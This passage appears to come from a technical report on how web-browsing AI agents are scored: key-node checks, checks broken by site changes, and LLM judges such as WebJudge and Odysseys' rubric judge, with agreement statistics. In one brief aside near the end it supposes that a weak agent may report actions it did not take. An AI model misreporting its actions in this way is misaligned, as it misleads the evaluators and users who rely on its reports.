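Zhang, Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest different essential states for different routes. In their example, the task is to delete YouTube in the Google Play Store. An annotator might require a click on "Uninstall", but if the app isn't installed, there is nothing to click and the user already has what they wanted. Separate lists complicate partial credit, though, because they can differ in length. A tester could calculate the share of states the agent reached on each list and keep the highest.

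#### Finding the alternatives

Somebody has to think of the other routes first, and asking one more person to do the task may not reveal them. If 3% of valid attempts avoid a node, a second valid recording has a 3% chance of showing such a route. A tester would need about 99 independent valid attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Agents can supply that many attempts. *WebGraphEval* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines attempts by many agents into a single weighted graph of actions. It uses both new attempts and those teams have already submitted to WebArena's leaderboard, and it requires no changes to the sites. A tester could use such a graph to look for successful attempts that bypass a proposed key node.

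The tester would have to judge whether those attempts succeeded without using the key nodes, for example by asking a person or checking the final state. If the tester counted an attempt as successful only if it passed every key node, no successful attempt could bypass one. Agents built on similar models may also share habits, so a hundred of their attempts could contain fewer distinct routes than a hundred attempts by people.

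### Graphs of subgoals

A graph can also show which checks depend on which. Xu, Chen and colleagues arrange each task's checkpoints in such a graph, with arrows from earlier checkpoints to later ones. A checkpoint opens only when the agent has passed every checkpoint that leads to it. After each action, the software tests all the open checkpoints. The agent can pass checkpoints on separate branches in any order, so if it has to change a phone setting and edit a file on the computer, it could start with either.

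The checkpoint graph is more flexible than a fixed sequence but stricter than Mind2Web-Live, where any node can pass at any time. It still fails a valid route that misses a node, because success requires every checkpoint. To allow alternatives, the graph would need a junction that lets the agent continue after passing any one of several checkpoints.

The checkpoints avoid some false failures because they inspect results rather than actions. If the task is to edit a file, the software checks that the file has changed and that the agent saved it, so the agent can use any editor. Xu, Chen and colleagues can do this because they control both machines, whereas a tester on a live site may see only a URL or a click.

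### Crediting earlier checks when the result is right

Another repair is to award the points for earlier checks when an agent passes the last one. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's dissertation that extends TheAgentCompany, gives this "make-good" credit on tasks that depend on a final product. For example, an agent that produces a correct spreadsheet gets credit for reading the source files even if the log of its actions lacks the expected keyword.

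The reasoning is sound when the final check is sufficient. An agent that produced the right result must have done everything necessary, so any earlier check it missed was wrong or too narrow. This repair doesn't require predicting the alternative routes.

A tester would have to apply make-good credit selectively on Mind2Web-Live. Pan and colleagues judged the final node sufficient in 46 test tasks. If they were right and the final check is accurate, make-good credit would remove false failures caused by earlier nodes in those tasks without creating false passes. In the other 58, it could turn a wrong attempt into a success. For example, an agent that typed the wrong ticket number in Delta's trip search would still reach the last URL and receive credit for the number too.

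Make-good credit also doesn't help an attempt that misses the final node. In one task, the last check is a click on "View Full Menu", and an agent that finds the right cinema menu through a search engine never makes that click. To credit this route, the annotator would have to replace the click with a check for the menu's page.

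## What happens to the checks when a website changes

Even a check that accepts every valid route can stop working, because a site's developers may change the site at any time. Four things can go wrong, and each needs a different response. The examples below are hypothetical and use the Yelp task of finding a mover in Honolulu.

| Event | Example | Result for a capable agent | What the tester should do |
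|---|---|---|---|
| The task becomes impossible | Yelp stops recording which movers offer virtual consultations | Fails | Remove or reword the task |
| The route changes | Yelp moves the sorting options into a menu | Passes, perhaps with more steps | Update the recorded path |
| The check breaks | Yelp renames the `sortby` parameter | Fails | Rewrite the check |
| The site treats the visitor differently | Yelp shows a CAPTCHA | Fails or loses time | Report the block separately or rerun the attempt |

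A broken check is the most misleading of these, because the agent fails after doing exactly what the user asked.

### One renamed parameter

Suppose Yelp renames `sortby` to `order`. An agent searches for movers in Honolulu, sets all three filters and sorts the list by rating. The user gets the right list, but the URL now contains `order=rating`, so the check on `sortby` fails. The agent gets credit for six of seven nodes and the task counts as a failure, just as if the agent had forgotten to sort.

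Renaming `attrs` would break more checks because three of the task's checks use it to detect filters. All three would fail, and the same agent would reach only four nodes.

Moving a button has a similar effect. If Steam's developers insert a new box just above the one with the add-to-cart link, a correct click no longer matches the stored path. The check could even start passing wrong attempts if the new box held a wish-list link with the same structure, because a click on that link would match.

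If every agent suddenly starts missing the same node, a change to the website may have broken the check or made the step harder, and you can't tell which from the scores alone. Someone has to look at the pages the agents reached, or repeat a route known to be correct and see whether it still passes.

A few broken checks are also easy to overlook in the overall results. If they fall equally on tasks the agent can and can't do, then:

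measured success rate = true success rate × (1 − share of tasks with a broken check)

If checks break in 5% of tasks, an agent that finishes 30% of tasks would have a measured rate of 28.5%. That drop is smaller than the usual variation between runs of the same agent. An agent that finishes 90% would drop to 85.5%, so broken checks lower strong agents' scores by more points and narrow the measured gap between strong and weak agents.

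### How quickly tasks go out of date

Two teams have measured how Mind2Web's tasks go out of date, but they counted different things. Pan and colleagues checked tasks while building Mind2Web-Live and again over the following months. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web dataset for their 2025 paper.

| Tasks checked | Period | What the team counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
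| 780 from Mind2Web | About a year after its release | Tasks that no longer worked on the live site | 96 (12%) |
| 542 in Mind2Web-Live | Three months | Tasks that had expired | 7 (1.3%) |
| 542 in Mind2Web-Live | Three months | Other tasks whose recorded path had changed | 11 (2.0%) |
| 650 from Mind2Web | About two years after its release | Tasks that were invalid or had an outdated path | 47% |

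The 47% includes tasks that people can still do by a different route, whereas the 12% covers only tasks that no longer work at all. The difference therefore doesn't mean that expiry quadrupled in a year.

None of these figures is a count of broken checks. The checks for some of the 11 tasks with changed paths may still have worked, since key nodes are supposed to remain valid when the route changes.

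The 7 expired tasks and 11 changed ones add up to 18, or 3.3% of tasks in three months. This is the closest comparison with the 47% that Xue and colleagues found. At a constant rate, 13% of tasks would have expired or changed after a year and 24% after two, about half of the 47%.

The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. Pan and colleagues excluded tasks with specific dates, and every task in Mind2Web-Live had already remained valid through a year of changes. Xue and colleagues sampled at random from the original dataset, which includes dated tasks. Eighteen is also a small number, so the true rate could easily be 50% higher.

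### The same site from another country

A site can also differ between two visitors on the same day. Pan and colleagues ran their GPT-3.5 agent from three countries, using Windows and Chrome each time. Its success rate was lowest from the United Kingdom, and the other measures show the same pattern.

| Country | Completion rate | Steps per node |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.2% | 3.03 |
| Singapore | 42.3% | 2.95 |
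| United Kingdom | 23.6% | 7.78 |

Moving from the United States to the United Kingdom lowered completion by 16.6 percentage points. The best and worst of the six models in the main 2024 results were 13.5 points apart, so the country can affect completion more than the choice of model.

The test doesn't show why the British runs went so badly. A visitor in Britain may have to dismiss a cookie banner, which uses up one of the agent's limited steps. Akkil and colleagues note that the sports site ESPN may leave the NHL off its home page in some places, so the agent has to take a longer route. The checks still work in both cases. But a site might send British visitors to a local version with different parameters, and then even a perfect attempt would fail the checks.

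A tester could distinguish between these explanations by asking a person to do the tasks from Britain. If the person passes the checks, the checks work there, and the low score reflects the agent's own difficulties.

Blocking can affect a whole benchmark at once. According to the WebCanvas instructions, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, Google had started blocking searches by agents. The instructions tell testers to get a key for Google's search service, which returns results directly to the software. This keeps the tests running, but the agent no longer has to deal with Google's own page.

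Akkil and colleagues set rules for such cases in their revision of WebVoyager. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site the task needs. The tester may retry an attempt if something outside the agent caused the failure, such as an outage, but not if the agent reasoned badly or its software had a bug. They also recommend running every test from an American address, and Pan and colleagues give similar advice. A fixed location makes scores easier to compare, but the scores are a poor guide to how an agent would work for someone in London.

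### How WebCanvas finds and repairs broken checks

Pan and colleagues preferred URL checks to element paths because designers can rearrange a page without changing its URL. Developers also have a reason not to rename URL parameters, since that can break existing links and bookmarks.

Some URL checks are still fragile. Target's URL for black hard-sided luggage contains a long string that looks like an internal code, which the shop might replace when it reorganises its catalogue. Pan and colleagues don't report how often each type of check broke, so their paper doesn't show how much longer URL checks last.

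WebCanvas replays the recorded paths on a schedule to find steps and checks that no longer work. For each step, the replay software uses the saved details to find the matching element on the live page, performs the action and reports any failure. An alert then prompts the person responsible for the data to read the report and make corrections.

The result of a replay narrows down the cause:

| What happens in the replay | Likely cause | Repair |
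|---|---|---|
| All steps and checks work | No change on this route | None |
| The steps work but a check fails | A broken check | Rewrite the check |
| A step fails, but a person can still do the task | A changed route | Record a new path and review the checks |
| A step fails, and a person can't do the task either | An impossible task | Delete or reword the task |
| The site shows a CAPTCHA | A blocked visitor | Try again later |

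The middle rows show why the process still needs a person. The software can't determine from a failed step whether the task is impossible or has only moved.

Replay can also miss a problem. Suppose Yelp adds a second search page with its own parameter names but keeps the old one. The recorded path still works and passes all its checks, so no alert goes out, even though an agent that uses the new page would fail.

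Pan and colleagues updated 18 tasks in three months, deleting the expired ones and re-annotating the others. They estimate that each update took about half as much human effort as annotating a new task, so the upkeep is equivalent to annotating about nine new tasks every three months, a small burden for a dataset of 542. The estimate may not include time spent checking false alarms or keeping the replay software working.

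### Whether anyone still maintains Mind2Web-Live

Regular maintenance of Mind2Web-Live appears to have stopped. In August 2026, iMeanAI's dataset page still gave 31 October 2024 as the date of its last update. The company was still maintaining the page after that date, since it updated other datasets in May 2025.

The software is harder to date. Ecosyste.ms gives 5 February 2025 as the date of the last changes sent to the WebCanvas code repository, but it collected that information less than an hour after those changes, so it wouldn't show any later ones. RepositoryStats' *iMeanAI / WebCanvas* dates from about nine months after the repository was created in June 2024. It puts the last change about a month before that, which fits the February date.

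These records aren't conclusive, because the WebCanvas website hosts its own copy of the tasks, which the team could have repaired without updating the public dataset. In December 2024 the team also said it was maintaining an up-to-date leaderboard.

If nobody has repaired the public checks since October 2024, many are probably out of date. At the rate from the three-month study, about a quarter of the tasks would have expired or changed by December 2026. The later figure for Mind2Web suggests the share could be closer to half. Before using the 104 test tasks, a tester would need to replay them or try them by hand.

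### The critics' benchmark also needs repairs

Xue and colleagues argue against using key nodes because coded rules are sensitive to changes in a site's functions or URLs, depend on annotation quality and are hard to extend to many more tasks. In their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, they replaced the rules with a language model that reads screenshots.

A renamed parameter doesn't affect a judge that reads screenshots, but such a judge can't make a task usable if the site no longer supports it. The 7 tasks that expired in the three-month study would have caused problems for any live benchmark. A judge could help with the other 11, but only if the changes broke the coded checks.

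The critics' own benchmark, *Online-Mind2Web*, still needs substantial maintenance. Its changelog lists 36 of its 300 tasks as updated on 3 November 2025 because they were no longer valid or involved sites with CAPTCHAs. The maintainers updated 10 more by 2 January 2026, bringing the total to 15% of the benchmark in the nine months after an earlier update in April 2025. Three of the six tasks updated in April had to be updated again in November.

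Xue and colleagues had anticipated this and promised to replace outdated tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. The changelog gives a date for each replaced task, so other teams can see which version they have. Even so, scores from different years come from slightly different tests.

If the number of replaced tasks is known, we can calculate the most that the replacements could have changed a score. In 2025, the best agent on Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on 61% of tasks. Yutori (2026), a company that develops web agents, reports 97.3% for its Navigator n1.5. The benchmark's changelog lists 49 different tasks updated by January 2026, or 16% of the total. Even if Operator had failed all 49 old tasks and would have passed all their replacements, its score would have risen by only 16 points. Most of the 36-point difference must come from something else, such as a better agent.

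#### When each team makes its own repairs

Agents are much harder to compare without a shared list of replacements. WebVoyager's creators did not actively maintain it, according to Akkil and colleagues, and teams removed different numbers of its 643 tasks. The last column below shows each agent's lowest possible success rate on the full set, assuming it would have failed every removed task.

| Agent | Tasks removed | Reported success rate | Lowest possible rate on all 643 |
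|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 55 | 89% | 81% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | 85.8% | 85% |
| Convergence | 3 | 82% | 82% |

The lowest rates are too pessimistic if some tasks really were impossible. But Browser Use's reported lead over Skyvern depends partly on which tasks its developers dropped. Google and OpenAI also removed tasks when testing their agents, but didn't say how many.

Rewriting a task can also change its difficulty. Skyvern's developers changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Akkil and colleagues recommend removing impossible tasks from the benchmark for everyone and recalculating all earlier scores. Teams can do this only if they keep their results for each task, not just the overall percentage.

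#### Stored answers and automatic repairs

Benchmarks with stored answers also go out of date. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent for WebRetriever, a set of information-finding tasks on live sites. On 13 of the 100 public tasks, the stored answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition of the quantity. For example, a gas's warming effect depends on whether it is measured over 20 or 100 years. The 13 therefore include some disagreements that site changes did not cause.

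Another 16 sites were unreachable from Han's network. Up to 29 of the 100 tasks could be affected by these problems, or fewer if some tasks have both. Han suggests storing a dated screenshot with each answer so a reviewer can see whether the answer was ever right.

Other testers drop the affected questions. *Web$hell* (2026) uses *WebWalkerQA*, a set of questions about information on websites, but excludes those whose source pages have disappeared or no longer contain the evidence, which leaves 420 questions.

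*PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the repair process. The benchmark has 2,524 requests on 317 live sites, and each request is based on recorded browsing sessions. Before a round of tests, software replays the sessions without calling a language model. A request stays in the benchmark if at least three replays reach the recorded final pages. Otherwise, a language model receives the request with its exact target and checks whether another route works.

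If both checks fail, the benchmark's maintainers try to repair the task, for example by replacing a discontinued product with a similar one. They exclude tasks they can't repair, and they publish dated versions of the benchmark with a list of exclusions.

The language model can recognise a changed route without a person's help. But if it fails, the task may be difficult rather than impossible, and removing difficult tasks would make the benchmark easier over time. On a benchmark with key nodes, someone still has to make sure the checks accept the new route, even when the model succeeds.

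### Checks that depend less on the page

Testers can try to write checks that are less likely to break when a website changes, instead of repairing old ones. All the available methods involve trade-offs.

#### Generating checks before each test

Software can create a task and its check shortly before the test, as Yutori's benchmark Navi-Bench appears to do. One task in the dataset *navi bench* is to find a one-bedroom apartment with a washer and dryer for under $3,500 in any of three New York neighbourhoods. The stored data lists the site, the location and a function that generates the task's configuration. The function belongs to a module for matching URLs on Apartments.com.

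This makes outdated details easier to replace. The check still depends on the site's URLs, however, so someone has to update the matching code if Apartments.com changes them.

A tester could also generate the stored answer from the live site. On Yelp, a script could tick the box labelled "Free Wi-Fi" just before the test and save whatever this added to the URL. The check would then still work if Yelp renamed the parameter. But the script would need repair if Yelp relabelled the box, and a mistake in the script would put the wrong answer into every check it generated.

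Navi-Bench itself has also changed. *Introducing Navigator* reports a score of 83.4% for Yutori's agent on the original benchmark, but Yutori's May 2026 results use a second version, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

#### Checking network requests

When an agent clicks a button, the browser usually sends a request to the site's server. A check on that request doesn't depend on where the button is or what its label says. On Steam, the check would still work after a redesign as long as the new button sent the same request. It would also accept an agent that pressed Enter instead of clicking.

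WebArena Verified, a corrected edition of the WebArena benchmark, uses this method. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) lists its other improvements as audited tasks and answers, checks that always give the same result for the same input, and data with a version history. WebArena Verified checks some tasks through the agent's answer and others through a specific request from the browser, according to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026).

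A check that requires a browser request can fail an agent that did the task correctly. *Securing Web Agents* tests an agent that can use a site's programming interface instead of its pages. Such an agent may make the right change without producing the expected browser request, so the researchers had to build a separate scoring system that could judge both this kind of agent and agents that use the pages.

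On a live site, a check on network requests can still break if developers change how the page communicates with the server. WebArena Verified avoids that problem because testers host the sites themselves. WebRetriever, which runs on live sites, combines network requests with URLs, actions and the final screenshot. Han reports that its verdicts on navigation agree with experts' verdicts 91.2% of the time.

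A benchmark that hosts its own sites can still lose tasks. *Web$hell* had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified because the benchmark's Wikipedia data was no longer available to download.

#### Changing a site on purpose

Testers who control a site can decide exactly what changes. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 149 tasks on 10 artificial websites, with coded checkpoints similar to key nodes. Each task runs once on the normal site and again under six kinds of disruption. One kind moves, rotates and resizes elements, another adds clutter and decoys to the page's code, and a third shows pop-ups.

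The table gives the share of checkpoints passed by three of the eight models, all since superseded, and by people.

| | Normal site | Altered layout | Cluttered code | Pop-ups | Double-click required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 54.8% | 57.9% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 49.6% | 39.8% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 41.6% | 51.5% | 42.3% | 28.9% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

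The human scores show that the tasks were still possible and that the checks still accepted valid attempts, so the models scored lower because they had trouble with the changes. On a live site, a 13-point drop like Claude's after a redesign could just as well come from broken checks.

However, Bai and colleagues chose the disruptions and their strength. Few real sites start requiring a double click where a single click used to work, so the results can't be used to predict how much an agent's score will fall after an ordinary redesign.

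TimeWarp uses more realistic changes. Ishmam and Marino based its six versions of each site on historical web pages and kept the 231 goals and underlying data the same. They found that agents working from screenshots were more vulnerable to design changes, and that agents working from text became brittle after training on only one version.

Ishmam and Marino's checks don't depend on a site's design, because they mostly look for a stored answer. Their shop, for instance, produces a unique confirmation code after an order, so they can check for a purchase without knowing which buttons the agent used. An outside tester can't add such a code to a real shop. Ishmam and Marino also use only three sites (an encyclopedia, a news service and a shop), far fewer than the 69 in Mind2Web-Live.

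Coded checks make mistakes even on sites that never change unexpectedly. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 artificial sites and checked agents' actions against the servers' records. Based on human review of 120 attempts, the coded checks gave the right verdict on an estimated 88.9% of tasks, compared with 92.2% for a language model that also saw screenshots.

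## Requirements judged by a language model instead of coded checks

Instead of coding checks, testers can state each requirement in words and ask a language model whether the agent met it. The score then depends on how well the model interprets the evidence rather than on the site's URLs.

### Key nodes, key points and rubric items

A key point is a requirement taken from the instruction and stated in words, such as "the mover offers virtual consultations". Someone can write it without visiting the site, whereas an annotator writes a key node from a recorded path. A rubric item is a requirement stated in words that gets its own verdict, usually from an LLM judge.

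The same attempt can score differently under coded checks than under requirements judged by a language model. For example, one Yelp task asks for the highest-rated mover in Honolulu that moves vehicles and large appliances and offers virtual consultations. Suppose an agent searches for "moving companies" in Honolulu, ticks the three filters, sorts by rating and opens the first listing. The verdicts in the last column assume a careful judge.

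| Coded check | Result | Worded requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL contains `yelp.` | Pass | The agent used Yelp | Met |
| `find_desc` equals `Movers` | Fail | The results are movers | Met |
| `find_loc` means Honolulu | Pass | The search covers Honolulu | Met |
| `sortby` equals `rating` | Pass | The agent chose the highest-rated mover | Met |
| `attrs` contains the three filters (three checks) | Pass | The mover offers the three services (three items) | Met |

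The agent gets six of seven nodes under the coded checks and fails the task. It gets full marks under the worded requirements because the results page visibly lists movers.

If the agent had searched for "Movers" but opened the second listing, it would have passed all seven coded checks, because they end at the sorted list, but it would have failed the requirement to choose the highest-rated mover.

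### WebJudge's three stages

Xue and colleagues built a judge called WebJudge for their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. It processes each attempt in three stages:

1. A language model reads the instruction and lists the key points.
2. A model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score at least 3.
3. A model reads the instruction, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of the agent's actions, then gives one verdict: success or failure.

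The second stage is meant to avoid problems with two earlier judges. Autonomous Evaluation uses only the last screenshot, so it can miss a filter that the agent set earlier. WebVoyager's judge uses every screenshot, which can overload the model. Attempts by OpenAI's Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots.

WebJudge therefore uses intermediate evidence, as key-node scoring does, but it gives no partial credit. The key points only guide the final verdict, so an agent that meets six of seven gets the same "failure" as one that meets none.

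The key points depend on the prompt as well as the instruction. The first-stage prompt forbids adding unstated requirements, but it also turns words such as "best" and "cheapest" into a requirement to use the site's sorting function. In the third stage, the judge must fail an agent that types all the requirements into the search box instead of setting filters, because the results might not meet them. A price filter must also match the request exactly, so an agent fails if it filters for items under $25 when the user wants something under $50.

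These rules bring back some of the rigidity of key nodes. An agent that looks for parking with free Wi-Fi by reading one Yelp listing after another would miss the key node for the filter, and WebJudge would probably fail it too. But a tester can relax WebJudge's rule for every task by editing one sentence, whereas key nodes need a new check for each task. Xue and colleagues' prompt for Online-Mind2Web already has one such exception, which lets the agent skip the filter if the page shows every available item.

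### Agreement with people on six agents

Xue and colleagues ran six agents on all 300 of their tasks. At least two people labelled each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows how often each of the three judges agreed with the human verdict when using o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Agent | Success rate according to people | Autonomous Evaluation | WebVoyager's judge | WebJudge |
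|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 79.7% | – | 85.3% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 85.7% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 86.0% | 79.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 68.0% | 74.3% | 82.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| Average | | 79.5% | 78.7% | 85.7% |

WebVoyager's judge has no score for SeeAct because it needs the agent's final reply, which SeeAct doesn't give.

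About two-thirds of WebJudge's lead over Autonomous Evaluation comes from the two strongest agents. For three of the four weaker agents, judging from the last screenshot alone worked almost as well. This is probably because a weak agent's failure is often obvious from the page where it stops, while a stronger agent is more likely to miss one requirement and still end on a plausible page.

#### False passes and false failures

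An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. The published figures make it possible to work this out, because the judge's disagreements with people are its false passes plus its false failures, and the gap between the two success rates is the false passes minus the false failures. For Operator's 300 attempts, of which people accepted 61.3%, this gives:

| Model used in WebJudge | Measured success rate | Agreement with people | False passes | False failures |
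|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 81.8% | 43 | 12 |
| o4-mini | 58.3% | 83.7% | 20 | 29 |

Changing the judge model shifted Operator's score by 13.5 percentage points, although the agreement rate rose by only about two points. GPT-4o overestimated the success rates of all six agents, while o4-mini underestimated them. Chance had much less effect. When Xue and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times with GPT-4o, the success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points.

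Success rates judged by o4-mini differed from those judged by humans by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 7.8 points for GPT-4o. The Online-Mind2Web maintainers therefore ask teams to use o4-mini. They also ask teams to exclude the agent's own statements from the evidence, and they keep separate leaderboards for human and automatic verdicts.

However, o4-mini isn't always the better model for WebJudge. Xue and colleagues also tested WebJudge on the attempts that Lù and colleagues had collected from five other benchmarks. With o4-mini, 82.0% of the attempts it passed were valid, but it also rejected many valid attempts. On WebArena, it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate at 33.3%, while experts put it at 55.1% and WebJudge with GPT-4o put it at 52.6%.

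#### Scores near 100%

Recent scores on Online-Mind2Web are so high that the judge's errors matter more than most differences between agents. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller reports 97% for an agent from his company, Browser Use, and Yutori reports a similar score for its own agent. In the 2025 test, WebJudge with o4-mini wrongly failed 29 of Operator's 184 valid attempts, or 16%. At that rate, a perfect agent would score about 84%.

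A score of 97% therefore means either that people gave the verdicts or that the judge wrongly failed far fewer attempts than it did in 2025. Wrong failures could have fallen because newer agents leave clearer evidence or because the judge has become too lenient. Human labels for a sample of the new attempts would show which reason is correct.

### A separate verdict for each requirement

*DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides shopping requests into three parts, which are product attributes (such as brand or colour), search filters (such as a minimum customer rating) and a sorting preference. GPT-4o developed the benchmark's 150 requests for live shopping sites from tasks in Mind2Web-Live and WebVoyager. It also uses the screenshots and the agent's answer to judge each part separately. A task succeeds only if every part in the request passes.

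GPT-4o agreed with people on 84% of verdicts about attributes, 80% about filters, 82% about sorting and 86% about whole tasks. Agreement on whole tasks can be higher than on the parts because a wrong verdict on one part doesn't always change the result. For example, if the agent sorted the list incorrectly, the task fails even if the judge is wrong about the colour.

As with *LlamaTouch*, high agreement can be misleading when most attempts fail, and a simple system combining GPT-4o with Google Search succeeded on only 7% of the requests.

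DeepShop's three verdicts are also coarser than key nodes. In the Yelp task, the filters for vehicles, large appliances and virtual consultations would share one verdict, so an agent that set only two of them would get no credit for either.

#### Odysseys

*Odysseys* (2026) goes further and judges each requirement separately. The benchmark has 200 long tasks on the live web, with instructions that average 272 words. Jang, Koh and colleagues collected browsing histories from 248 people and used GPT-5.4 to turn them into most of the tasks, then wrote another 30 themselves.

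One of the easier tasks is to find a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts with Parmesan and balsamic vinegar, check whether the cookware maker Le Creuset sells a certain pot in light green, and find a video about installing a dishwasher. The agent must leave all three pages open. Key nodes for this task would be hard to write because the recipe could be on any of thousands of sites. A rubric item can instead require a recipe page that shows both ingredients, the title, the oven temperature and the cooking time.

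The 200 tasks have 1,225 items in total, with 3 to 12 per task. Each item has a requirement and a description of how to verify it. A language model drafted the items along with the tasks, and a researcher checked each item. To score an attempt, the judge receives one item at a time with the agent's full list of actions and every screenshot, and decides whether the agent met that item. If a CAPTCHA or another block prevented the agent from meeting an item, the item counts as failed.

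Jang and colleagues explain on the benchmark's website that an item passes if any step in the attempt satisfies it. This "ever reached" rule has the same weakness here as it does for key nodes. An agent that opened the Le Creuset page and later closed it might keep its credit, even though the user wanted the page left open.

Each agent gets two scores. The averaged score is the average share of a task's items that the agent met, and the perfect score is the share of tasks in which it met every item. These scores correspond to the completion rate and the task success rate for key nodes.

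### Testing the item judge with kappa

To compare judges, Jang and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement rate for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The published figures for single items imply that people accepted about 75% of them and the judge 77%. If both had accepted items at random at those rates, they would have agreed 0.75 × 0.77 + 0.25 × 0.23 = 64% of the time. They actually agreed 92.3% of the time, so kappa is (0.923 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64), or 0.79.

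Jang and colleagues had people label 120 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and compared the labels with three kinds of automatic verdict.

| Verdict | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Each item separately | 92.3% | 0.788 |
| Each task, requiring every item | 92.6% | 0.849 |
| Each task, from WebJudge | 75.2% | 0.508 |

The published precision and recall figures imply that the item-by-item method produced about 7 false passes and 2 false failures at the task level, while WebJudge produced about 9 false passes and 21 false failures. Most of the difference comes from WebJudge rejecting good work.

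Longer tasks could be one reason. WebJudge did noticeably worse on Odysseys than on the shorter tasks it was built for, where the results Xue and colleagues published for their six agents imply kappas between 0.65 and 0.74. This supports Jang and colleagues' argument that a single verdict becomes less reliable as attempts get longer.

#### How fair the comparison was

The item judge worked from the same rubric items that people checked when labelling the attempts, which gave it an advantage unrelated to its separate verdicts. WebJudge had to derive its own key points from the instruction and apply its strict rules about filters and sorting. A fairer test would give WebJudge the rubric items in place of its key points. If it still did worse, separate verdicts would be the likely reason.

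Jang and colleagues don't clearly establish that rubric scoring and WebJudge used the same model. They name Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge "for all our experiments", which suggests that both methods used it, but the sentence is about rubric scoring. If WebJudge ran on Gemini, it wasn't the version with 85.7% agreement, which used o4-mini. If it ran on o4-mini, the comparison is between different models as well as different methods.

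All the labelled attempts came from one agent. WebJudge's agreement with people varied by seven points across the six agents in its test, and an item judge's agreement might vary as much. A weak agent may fail in ways that are easier to detect, or it may more often report actions it didn't take.

It is also unclear how many items people labelled. Jang and colleagues report agreement across 1,225 items, the number in all 200 tasks, but people labelled only 120 attempts. An earlier draft had only 120 tasks, with 699 items, and people labelled Opus 4.6's attempts at all 120 tasks. The labels in the later version probably cover the same tasks. If so, nobody has checked the judge on the 80 hard tasks added since.

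In the draft, kappa was 0.705 for items, 0.717 for whole tasks and 0.501 for WebJudge. The item-by-item method beat WebJudge in both versions, but its task-level lead grew from 0.22 to 0.34, so the size of its advantage is less certain than its direction.

### What agents score on Odysseys

The table shows how four of the models did with a limit of 100 steps per task.

| Model | WebJudge | Averaged score | Perfect score |
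|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.0% | 68.9% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.5% | 55.4% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 49.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 18.0% | 42.6% | 13.5% |

WebJudge ranks Sonnet above GPT-5.4, but both rubric scores reverse that order. WebJudge is also stricter than the perfect-score metric for the top three models but more lenient for Qwen. Without human labels for the other models, we can't tell which method is more accurate for them.

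Opus finished 44.5% of the tasks and met about 44% of the items in the rest. It finished 97.8% of the easy tasks but only 11.0% of the hard ones. Many of its failures were due to the step limit. When Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps, the share of tasks it finished rose to 76.5%, a much larger change than the judge's errors could plausibly explain.

They also measure efficiency as the share of items met divided by the number of steps. As with WebCanvas' efficiency score, an agent can score higher by giving up early. An agent that meets one of six items in five steps scores 3.3% per step, while one that meets all six in 80 steps scores 1.25%.

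Newer agents have overtaken these models. *Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, reports state-of-the-art results on Odysseys and Online-Mind2Web for an agent that controls the browser by writing code instead of choosing one click at a time. Such an agent could do several steps in one script without taking a screenshot after each, which would leave a judge with fewer screenshots to check.

Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents*, a ranking updated on 29 October 2026, covers more recent models. It uses 180 tasks on live sites and a judge that applies a weighted rubric. GPT-6.1 Sol leads the general-purpose models with 81.3 out of 100 and costs $1.92 per task. GPT-6 Astra scores 77.9 and costs $10.77 per task. These scores aren't comparable with those on Odysseys because the tasks and weights differ. Browser Use also enters its own model in the ranking.

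### Fixed items, quotations and abstention

WebJudge creates a new list of key points for every attempt, so two agents doing the same task may face slightly different requirements. Odysseys avoids this by setting the list in advance, but a language model can still omit a requirement or invent one.

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) adds several safeguards. It develops its method on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which agents use software tools but not live websites. Each task has an official test program, and the judge reads a log of commands and outputs instead of screenshots.

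Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a checklist from the task's instruction and the code of its official test, without seeing any attempt at the task. Every item must quote the instruction word for word, and a script confirms that the quotation matches. The researchers then freeze the list and use it for every attempt.

Quoting the instruction doesn't guarantee that an item is fair. For the Yelp parking task, an item that required the Wi-Fi filter could quote "free Wi-Fi". But a reviewer could at least see that the instruction mentions Wi-Fi but doesn't mention a filter.

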